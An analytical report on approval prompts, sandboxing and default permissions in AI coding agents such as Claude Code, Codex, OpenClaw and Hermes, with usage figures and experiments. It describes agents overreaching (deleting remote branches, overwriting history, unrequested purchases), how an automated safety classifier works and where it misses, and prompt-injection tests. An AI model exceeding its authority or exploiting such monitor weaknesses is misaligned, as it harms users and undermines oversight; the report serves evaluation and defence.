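Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code that can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent lists the branches on the server and proposes deleting those that look old.

1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. A narrow allow-rule, such as one for a code formatter, lets an action through. Auto mode sets aside rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as one approving every Python command, because those commands would never reach the classifier.
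2. Actions that change nothing, including file reads and searches, run immediately. Edits inside the project folder do too, because the user can review them with version control. The agent can therefore list and read what it needs.
3. Other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. The deletion is one of these.
4. In a first pass, the classifier gives only a yes or a no and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass and run.
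5. If the first pass flags an action, a second pass reasons about it before deciding. Here it should block the deletion, because the loss would be permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
6. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, then looks for a safer way or asks the user.
7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In an automated run with nobody to ask, it stops.

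The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive file contents or web pages, so a prompt injection in them cannot influence it directly. The agent does read them, so a separate scanner checks incoming content and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. A drawback of this design is that if the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got the number from a search result or made it up.

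By default the classifier trusts only the project the user is working in, and more than twenty rules list what it should block. These cover irreversible deletion, sending data to outside services, weakening security and bypassing review. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets to an external destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Because the agent can read files without a check, keys are protected mainly when it tries to use or send them.

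Adding the second pass reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. Of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while both passes together blocked 0.4%. Of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the first pass alone to 17%, or about nine actions, with both. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

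Anthropic also worked with the safety company Apollo Research to test the classifier on synthetic attacks, and used the results to reduce its miss rate from 12% to 7%. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models. None succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded on average in bypass mode, without additional safeguards. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, this test gives little indication of how much the classifier adds.

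In the Downloads example, the faulty script would go to the classifier because it deletes files outside a project. The classifier could compare the script's path with the user's request to tidy the Downloads folder, and might detect a mistake that an inattentive user, or one who cannot read Python, might miss.

### Codex and the rebuilt Open Interpreter

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for approval and isolation. OpenClaw can run Codex as a component. According to OpenClaw's guide to permission modes, its "auto" mode typically sets the Codex approval policy to "on-request", sends the requests to an automatic reviewer, and sets the sandbox to "workspace-write". OpenClaw chooses these values, so they may differ from Codex's own defaults.

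Because approval and the sandbox have separate settings, users can give up one protection and keep the other. With approval set to "never" and the sandbox set to "workspace-write", the agent works unattended but can change only files in its workspace. With approval on and the sandbox set to "danger-full-access", it can reach the whole machine but has to ask first. Combining "never" with "danger-full-access" removes both protections. OpenClaw's developers call that combination unsafe, and their "auto" mode overrides it.

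If the workspace is the Downloads folder, the sandbox would stop the faulty script from deleting a file in the home folder, but a workspace restriction in the agent's own code might not.

Trajectory Labs also ran its attacks on Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The setting made a large difference for this model, which resists injections less reliably. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid for the test. It notes that OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer shortly before the results came out.

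If Pozo Ramos's second-hand account of its 2026 rebuild is right, Open Interpreter also has Codex's sandbox. It would then have gone from no isolation by default to a sandbox, which is also stricter than Auto-GPT's practice of running shell commands on the host. How often it asks for permission depends on the approval policy. Only the project's own code or documentation could confirm this account.

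### Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is another assistant that users run themselves and can reach through a terminal or chat services. As of November 2026, Nous Research's *Security* describes how the program checks every command against a list of dangerous patterns, including recursive deletion, changes to system settings and downloaded scripts that go straight into the shell. A command that matches nothing on the list runs without a prompt.

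By default, a second language model assesses any command that does match a pattern. It approves the command if the risk is low, refuses it if the danger is real, and refers it to the user if the risk is unclear. If the user does not answer within five minutes, Hermes refuses the command. A stricter setting, "manual", refers every match to the user. Commands that match no pattern still run without approval, so even under this setting Hermes requires approval less often than Auto-GPT did by default.

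The list covers commands but not what a Python script does internally. In the Downloads example, a recursive delete command would match the list, but a Python script that deletes the same files with Python's own functions would not. Hermes runs that script without a prompt if the user typed the request in a local session. If the request came through a messaging service, Hermes asks for approval once for the whole script.

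Users can answer a prompt with "always", which saves a permanent permission. Hermes can also search the past 90 days of approvals and suggest permissions for the most frequent ones. For example, it can suggest allowing every "git push" command after 14 approvals. It applies a suggestion only if the user selects it, and it never suggests permissions for recursive deletions or administrator commands, even if the user has approved them often.

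The "--yolo" flag turns off the prompts and displays a red banner as a reminder. Even in that mode, Hermes's code blocks a few catastrophic commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. Open Interpreter relied instead on the model's training for this protection.

In Hermes, isolation depends on which backend the user selects for running commands. The local backend provides none, while others use a Docker container or a remote machine. In a container, Hermes skips the check for dangerous patterns, on the grounds that the container protects the host. Commands can still damage files that the container shares with the host.

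Hermes keeps its secrets in files under "~/.hermes". It removes provider keys from the environment of local commands, and by default passes none of the host's variables to a Docker container. This is stricter than Auto-GPT's container install, where every script inherited the keys. An add-on can still declare that it needs a particular variable, which Hermes then passes through. The agent's file tools block reading ".env" files and writing to places such as the folder for SSH keys, which give access to other computers. They can write almost anywhere else unless the user sets a folder limit. Nous Research acknowledges that a shell command can still open or overwrite the protected files.

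By default, Hermes can also borrow the login stored by Codex or Claude Code if it has no working login of its own for OpenAI's Codex service or Anthropic. Codex stores its login in "~/.codex/auth.json", and Claude Code uses "~/.claude/.credentials.json" or Keychain, Apple's password store. Nous Research recommends that people who run these programs side by side turn borrowing off, because two programs that share a login can lock each other out.

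### Looser or stricter than Auto-GPT

In the table, "looser" and "stricter" are relative to Auto-GPT's native install in the second half of April 2023.

| Agent and period | Approval | Place of execution | File reach | Keys | How to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, July 2026 | Looser: no prompts | Looser: host, with shell; sandbox optional | Looser: everything the user's account can reach | Looser: files that the agent's commands can open | Prompts and sandbox are already off |
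| Claude Code, original default | Slightly looser: asks before commands and edits, not before reads | Looser: host, with shell; sandbox optional | Looser: no fixed folder, but asks before changes | Mixed: file or Keychain; approved commands could open the file | "--dangerously-skip-permissions"; broad allow-rules |
| Claude Code, Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 | Looser: classifier replaces the user | Looser: host, with shell; sandbox optional | Looser: free edits in the project; classifier judges changes elsewhere | Mixed: storage as before; classifier watches for leaks | Switch to bypass mode |
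| Codex, as OpenClaw's "auto" mode sets it | Looser: automatic reviewer | Mixed: shell is on, but in a sandbox | Mixed: scripts can change the workspace, but the sandbox confines them | Similar: login in a file | "never" with "danger-full-access" |
| Hermes Agent, local backend, November 2026 | Looser: second model judges listed commands; others run | Looser: host, with shell | Looser: no fixed folder; some protected paths | Mixed: hidden from commands' environment, but the files are readable | "--yolo" |

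None of these agents is stricter than Auto-GPT on approval. OpenClaw is the most clearly looser, with more permissive defaults than Auto-GPT on all four settings. Claude Code's original default came closest to Auto-GPT's, but Anthropic has since replaced it for most individual customers.

Much of the difference in isolation comes from shell access. Auto-GPT ran without it by default, but a coding agent needs to run tests and install packages, which is hard without shell commands. Developers who want a useful coding agent therefore have to choose whether to run shell commands on the host or in a sandbox. Only the Codex configuration in the table uses a sandbox.

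Looser settings do not make an agent more dangerous in every respect. Auto-GPT had no classifier to judge its commands and no scanner for prompt injections, and its users could approve ten commands at a time with "y -10". But an attentive user who approved commands one at a time had more control over Auto-GPT than users get by default in OpenClaw, Hermes or auto mode.

### Signs of descent

The later agents mostly use different names for these settings. Auto-GPT had "continuous mode" and Open Interpreter had "--auto-run", while OpenClaw and Hermes use "YOLO" and Claude Code uses "bypassPermissions". Developers can borrow an idea and rename it, so the different names do not rule out influence.

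Developers' stated reasons for their choices do not depend on an earlier project either. OpenClaw's developers justify the missing prompts by the trust between one user and their own assistant. Anthropic cites approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after answering many prompts. Nous Research skips its checks in containers because the container protects the host.

Later developers may still have credited a 2023 agent, since user guides rarely record where an idea came from. A credit is more likely to appear in code histories, design discussions or interviews. Only a search of those sources could support a finding that no credit exists, so direct descent remains an open question.

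The only reported case of shared code is Open Interpreter, a 2023 project that was rebuilt on Codex, so the code passed from a later agent to an earlier one.

The evidence that settings pass between current agents is clearer. OpenClaw can run Claude Code as a component, and OpenClaw's approval policy takes precedence in the sessions it manages. If that policy is YOLO, OpenClaw starts Claude Code in bypass mode, even if the user's launch settings for Claude Code specify another mode. If it is restrictive, Claude Code starts in Manual. A user who set Claude Code to prompt for approval but left OpenClaw's defaults unchanged would therefore get no prompts from either program.

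## Records of how people configure agents

Many people who use Claude Code change its default settings. Anthropic, which can see how its customers use the program, published several figures on this in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the new default. It used them to justify that change, so it had a reason to pick figures that make manual approval look bad. They are still useful because most describe people who started with a default that required approval for commands and edits.

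### Approvals, allow-rules and bypass mode

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Because these are shares of prompts and plans, someone who answers 200 prompts a day affects the figures far more than someone who answers five. Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or the period covered. In March, it had reported an approval rate of 93%, but it did not explain how it counted either time, so the rise may not mean that users became less critical.

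An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users were careless, because someone who reads every proposed command closely will still approve 97% of them if 97% are harmless. Anthropic concedes that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, seems to have thought the same about his own prompts. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that, before auto mode existed, Zhou built a tool that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

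The figure for plans shows that users push back on some of what Claude Code proposes. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command. A user may prefer another design, while few people care which command lists a folder. Telling careful approval from careless approval requires knowing which commands were dangerous, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

The 97% also excludes every command that ran without a prompt. Some ran because of an allow-rule, a saved setting that approves a class of commands in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version (Anthropic does not define "active") had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands.

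Many of these rules are very broad. For example, the rule "Bash(python:*)" approves any command that starts Python. Because a Python script can delete files or send them over the internet, Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to approving every shell command. With this rule, the faulty script in the Downloads example would run without a prompt even in Claude Code's manual mode.

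Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command outright and that another 43% have rules for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs JavaScript. It is unclear what these are percentages of:

- If they are shares of all active command-line users, then 48% of those users have a very broad rule, and almost everyone who made a rule made a broad one.
- If they are shares of the people who made a rule, then slightly under half of the rule-makers have a broad one, or about 24% of active users.

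Either way, at least about a quarter of active command-line users had approved almost anything in advance. Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, but does not make clear which share it means.

Two further figures concern the removal of prompts. The first is that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure counts someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command the same as someone who does all their work in bypass mode. Anthropic doesn't specify what period the figure covers, or whether "users" again means active users of the command-line version.

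The second is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The share of users who work that way may be different, because people who open many sessions are counted many times. Zhou, for example, often has three or four open at once. Some of the bypass sessions may also have run inside a container, where bypass mode is much less dangerous. Anthropic does not report how many did, so the figure measures how often people gave up approval but not how often they also gave up isolation.

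### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared what went wrong under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change in the local workspace, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on), and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

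Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, so they do not show which mode had serious unintended harm more often. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions, serious unintended harm would have turned up in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. If the pipeline flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would look much better.

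Users also chose their own mode, possibly according to the risk. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand, as Anthropic recommends. If many people do this, manual sessions involve more chances to damage something important, so they would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at catching it. The gap at lower severity levels is some evidence against this explanation, since an agent can do minor damage anywhere.

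The grading also adds some uncertainty. In a manual session the user had usually approved the harmful action at a prompt, so the model had to classify the action as one the user had asked for or had only allowed. Anthropic does not report how often human graders agreed with the model. It also reports no results for bypass mode, the relevant comparison for a quarter of interactive sessions.

### How settings change with experience

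Six months earlier, Anthropic had published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a broader study of how much independence people give agents. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Users who stopped approving individual actions may still have been supervising. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Watching works for a mistake that develops over several minutes but does little against a single command that deletes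 the wrong folder, because the files are gone before the user can interrupt.

The rise from 20% to 40% may not show individuals changing their habits. To reach 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, a user had to average about five a day. People who work that intensively may have preferred to skip approvals from the beginning, and skipping them makes it easier to run many sessions. Anthropic notes that its default setting also affects the rise, because everyone starts with manual approval and those who dislike it need time to change the setting.

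The 20% figure for newer users is relevant to what made unchecked operation normal. Approval fatigue can explain why someone gives up prompts after months of answering them. It explains less well why people who have used the program only a few times do so, though 50 sessions may already bring hundreds of prompts. Some of these newcomers may have expected an agent to work without asking because of a colleague, a tutorial or another agent. Figures for the first session would help separate the two explanations.

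The study also covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. A person was involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%). A model made these estimates from the context of each action. When Anthropic checked them, it found the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower.

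### Settings files in public repositories

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot see its usage data, but they can read settings files that developers have put online. Claude Code keeps a user's allow-rules for a project in a file called "settings.local.json". Developers normally leave this file out of what they publish, but many do not. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of them from GitHub and counted the rules:

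| Rule | What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| rm | Delete files and folders | 22.2% |
| curl | Download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
| git push | Send code changes to a shared server | 19.7% |
| Python | Run any Python script | 14.5% |
| Node | Run any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| bash | Run any shell command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding something. UpGuard also explains how users can create broad rules without much thought. After a user has approved several similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule for them, and the proposed rule may cover the command with any arguments. Someone who has approved three Python scripts may be offered a rule that approves all Python scripts. Similarly, Auto-GPT's prompt included an option, "y -N", to reduce the number of prompts.

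UpGuard's press release *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) overstates the result. The study counted files, and one developer can have a file for every project. About a fifth of the files had rules that permit deleting, downloading or publishing, which is risky but is not unrestricted access. The rule for bash, which comes closest to what the headline describes, was in 2.6% of files.

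UpGuard's finding about the search command "find" also needs a correction. UpGuard found a rule approving this command in 29% of files and called it dangerous because "find" has an option, "-exec", that runs any other command. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, at first made the same assumption, but removed 62 findings after reading in Claude Code's documentation that a general rule for "find" does not approve commands that use "-exec" or "-delete". They consulted the documentation in September 2026, so the exception may be newer than UpGuard's January study.

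Kapner and colleagues, most of them at the software company Red Hat, examined public repositories in which people share agent configurations. Of 2,660 repositories with a combination of agent components, 67 (2.5%) had settings that approved all shell commands or gave broad access to a program that can run code. Only 533 of the repositories contained settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points), and among those the share was 12.6%. Broad approvals also appeared in "skills", reusable sets of instructions for an agent. In Claude Code, an approval in a skill lasts only until the user's next message. In total, 6.2% of the 2,660 repositories had broad approvals in their settings or skills.

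A broad rule in a shared repository can spread much as a value in AutoGen's sample code could, because people who copy the project also copy its settings. Whether the rule takes effect depends on the program and on the user's other settings. Since version 2.1.257, for example, a project's settings file can no longer put Claude Code into bypass mode.

The shares in these studies are much lower than Anthropic's 43% for interpreter rules, but all the figures could be right. If a developer with ten projects has approved all Python commands in one of them, Anthropic would count one user out of one with a broad rule, while UpGuard would count one file out of ten. The studies also cover different months and people. Kapner and colleagues looked for repositories whose owners advertise their agent tooling and expect others to read the settings, while UpGuard's files come from people who published something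 that usually stays private.

According to *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%) declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of 24,436 files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code. Where a file declares no permissions, the program's default or the user's own settings apply, so the other 99.5% of agents did not necessarily run without limits. For Claude Code at the time, those settings normally meant manual approval. Many of the files, such as Copilot instructions, mainly tell the agent how to write code, so few people would put permissions there. The agent files were also much newer, with a median age of 4 months against 17 for the GitHub Actions files.

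*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) should make better counts possible, because it provides the full content of 18,167 configuration files for five coding tools. Researchers could use it to compare permissions across tools with different defaults, which would give more direct evidence about the influence of defaults than any study of Claude Code alone.

### OpenClaw gateways on the open internet

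Some OpenClaw users have changed a safe default and opened their gateways to outside connections. Outsiders can measure this by scanning the internet, because a scan normally finds only gateways that have been opened this way. Scans began in January 2026, when the project suddenly became popular. It was then called Clawdbot and, for a few days, Moltbot.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed gateways on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 for the security company Bitsight over almost two weeks. A third company, SecurityScorecard, first found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that SecurityScorecard's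 count soon passed 135,000. For the end of March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 from a search of Censys's data, while *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats reports of more than 500,000.

| Period in 2026 | Exposed gateways | Reported by | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages titled with one of the project's two earlier names |
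| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | All distinct gateways seen in daily scans of the default port |
| By 12 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | Gateways at 28,663 internet addresses |
| By 12 February | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | Later count by the same company |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Gateways that responded to a scan around that day |
| Late March | Over 500,000 | *ASTELD* | Second-hand figure from "live checks" |

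The figures differ partly because they measure different things. A cumulative count includes gateways that were online for only one day, and a single internet address can have several gateways behind it. CyberDesserts attributes the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 to owners who closed their gateways after the bad publicity. That may be partly true, but the two figures come from different companies' scanners, so some of the fall could be due to a difference in method. Two estimates for late March differ by a factor of eight, so no trend after February is reliable.

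Cruz explains how people came to expose their gateways. Many wanted to reach the assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and configured the gateway during setup to listen on all network connections. When they then opened the control page from home, it didn't work because the connection was unencrypted. The error message recommended safer ways to connect but also named the setting, "allowInsecureAuth", that would let the page work anyway. Users who changed it still had to enter a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted even the single letter "a".

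Other users put a reverse proxy in front of the gateway to forward outside connections to it. The gateway then treated every connection as local, which could leave it without authentication. In both cases, users started with a secure default and loosened it step by step because it interfered with what they wanted to do.

Censys found that most exposed gateways still required a token, so an exposed gateway is not necessarily open to strangers. But according to Krebs on Security (2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, described hundreds of exposed servers and warned that a misconfigured control page lets outsiders read the agent's whole configuration, including every key and password in it.

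The scans can't detect whether a gateway's owner uses approval prompts or a sandbox, which are the settings that matter most here. All of them predate the early April release that made running without prompts the default. They also miss every gateway that kept the default address, so they can't show what share of users changed it. The only evidence on isolation is an impression from James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, who told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on their personal devices without isolating it first.

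### Credentials in published packages

An allow-rule can also leak credentials. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to publish a package and permanently approves a proposed command that contains their access token. Claude Code then saves the command, including the token, in `settings.local.json`. *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (Williams, 2026) reports that this file can be published with the project on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, unless the developer has excluded it.

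For *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, the AI security company Lakera checked about 46,500 new or updated npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of these files, 33 contained credentials, which is about one in thirteen of the files but fewer than one in a thousand of the packages checked.

The credentials included npm and GitHub tokens and, in one rule, a username, password and email address. Most were keys to the developer's other accounts. The cause of the leak differs from that of leaks through the plain ".env" file of 2023. Developers have long known not to publish ".env" files, and many tools warn them about it, but few would expect a list of approved commands to contain a password. Lakera's count covers a single period, so it cannot show whether agents have made leaks more common since 2023. Measuring that would require yearly counts of leaked keys,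 adjusted for the growing number of people who have such keys.

### The missing baseline for 2023

None of these records goes back to the first open agents. The earliest usage figures here, for Claude Code's newer users, begin almost two and a half years after Auto-GPT's release. The records do not include how many Auto-GPT users ran continuous mode or how often others typed "y -N". Without such figures, nobody can measure whether people supervise agents less than they did in 2023. The quarter of sessions run in bypass mode might be a larger share than in 2023, or a smaller one if most of Auto-GPT's early users ignored the warning.

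It is hard to determine how many people ran Auto-GPT without approving each command, because it ran on users' own machines and the "--continuous" flag left no trace in the settings file. OpenAI received Auto-GPT's requests to its models, and their timing might give a hint, since a user who reads each command causes irregular pauses. But if the user quickly typed "y" each time, the timing would look much the same as with no approval at all.

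Other records from 2023 could partly fill the gap. Download figures would give an upper limit on the number of users but wouldn't show their settings. Forum posts would show that some people used continuous mode and why, though people who post are more likely to be enthusiasts or to have had trouble. A survey from that spring would be better, if it asked about approvals. Startup scripts that users wrote and published in 2023 could also help, because some would contain the "--continuous" flag. Researchers would have to exclude the project's own script for continuous mode, which came with the program whether or not anyone used it.

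Two of Auto-GPT's other settings, shell commands and the workspace restriction, would be easier to study because users changed them in the ".env" file, and some people publish such files by mistake. Counting the published files from 2023, as UpGuard did with Claude Code's settings files, would give a rough estimate of the share of users who switched on shell commands and the share who lifted the workspace restriction.

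Even a good baseline would compare different groups of people. Many who tried Auto-GPT in 2023 were experimenting, while much of Claude Code's use is professional software work, where a prompt every minute is more disruptive and a mistake can do more harm. Even without a baseline, the records from Claude Code show that permissive practice does not require a permissive default, because large numbers of users removed the approval prompts that were on by default.

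## Experiments on approval prompts and default settings

People who leave approval prompts on don't necessarily read them, and Claude Code's 97% approval rate can't show how many do. In an experiment, researchers can plant a dangerous command and count how many people refuse it.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

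Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
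| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. To stop those six extra commands, users would have to go back to answering every prompt.

If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, rather than six. The commands that got past the classifier may therefore have been harder for people to recognise too, which would make a person a poor backup for it. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 116 could be repeats of a single command that the classifier misjudged every time.

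Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the approvals, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since Anthropic does not explain how it chose the moment for the swap, and those testers may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

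Anthropic sells the product that performed best in the experiment, and the setting was artificial. Testers lost nothing by approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment, and stopping to investigate it slowed down their paid work, so some may have approved commands that they would refuse on their own laptops. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual.

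Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% figure is consistent with two explanations. Perhaps about one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, or perhaps everyone read some prompts and usually missed the dangerous one. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have distinguished between these explanations. The difference matters because a company could give approval rights to the careful readers if it knew who they were.

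The study counts only the dangerous commands that each reviewer stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode rarely blocked ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test, so its classifier does not simply block everything. But the planted commands were "clearly dangerous", and the classifier had done worse on real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The faulty script in the Downloads example would probably be harder for both reviewers to catch than the planted commands, because its only fault is the folder where it starts.

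All the testers had approval prompts, and none could choose another mode as part of the experiment. The result is therefore evidence about how well prompts work, but not about whether a default changes what people choose later.

### Willison's response and an outside test

Willison responded the day after the announcement. He agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. He was more worried about prompt injection, which the tester study did not cover, than about accidental damage. Anthropic relied on the Trajectory Labs test for evidence on prompt injection, and no attack on auto mode succeeded in that test. Willison wanted "more independent confirmation" of this result and described a kind of malicious software that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He planned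 to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small experiment on approval from the same month, conducted without company backing. It analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

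One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The group with the model blocked 53.9%, and the group with rules blocked about 40%. These rates are much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, partly because the studies were designed differently. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, whereas a developer has to work out what a command will do. More than a third of Yan's actions went too far, so participants had good reason to keep checking. Anthropic's testers could see dozens of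 harmless prompts and only one bad one. Some of Yan's unrequested actions were also harmless, and 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

The second group's result supports Anthropic's case more than is apparent from the percentages. The model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so any that ran had been approved by a person. If the model had instead blocked every action it referred, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 required actions. Answering 10 prompts each instead of 18 did not lead participants to refuse more of the unrequested actions, although a session of about 11 minutes is too short to tire anyone much.

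Writing rules in advance helped least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan treats the comparison of approval rates with caution, because people in this group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Assignment to groups was also only partly random, since people recruited later all joined the group with rules.

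This is still weak evidence for automated review. The model came from Anthropic, made each decision once, before the study, and reviewed only 18 scripted actions. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

### Why people stop reading prompts

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied it with brain scans and eye tracking while participants looked at computer warnings over a five-day week. Attention fell during the week and recovered only partly between days. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better.

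The researchers then tested whether people's decisions also changed. Each weekday for three weeks, students picked three apps from an online store, installed them on their own Android phones and ranked them. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or recording sound at any time, and quizzed them to check that they knew the list. The researchers secretly ran the store and controlled which permissions each warning displayed.

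Among the 102 students in the analysis, the share of forbidden requests rejected fell from 87% to 64%, although the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. The share fell more slowly among students randomly assigned to warnings whose appearance kept changing. Students also rejected more of the requests after a break of at least a day.

The other students saw warnings that looked the same every time except for the permissions listed. An agent's approval prompts are similar, since each shows a new command in the same layout. In most other respects, the students had an easier task. They knew exactly which four requests to refuse, and about a third of their warnings contained one. Claude Code can ask a user to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day, few of them dangerous, and the user has to judge each one without a list. Users' attention to agent prompts could plausibly fall at least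 as far as the students' did. But the students had little reason to care about the apps they were testing, and a developer working on a live service may stay alert for longer.

The closest precedent for the swapped prompt is an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise. People saw a dialog repeatedly in quick succession, and when its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. The similarity to Anthropic's 13.6% is probably a coincidence, since Anthropic measured refusals rather than noticing. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

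Habits can also carry over from one program to another. *Trained to accept?* describes a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent request. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly they seemed to accept it. The researchers attributed this to years of clicking through such agreements, though they did not measure users' past behaviour. If they are right, Anthropic's testers may already have had the habit when they arrived, which would help explain why they approved most dangerous commands even early in the session.

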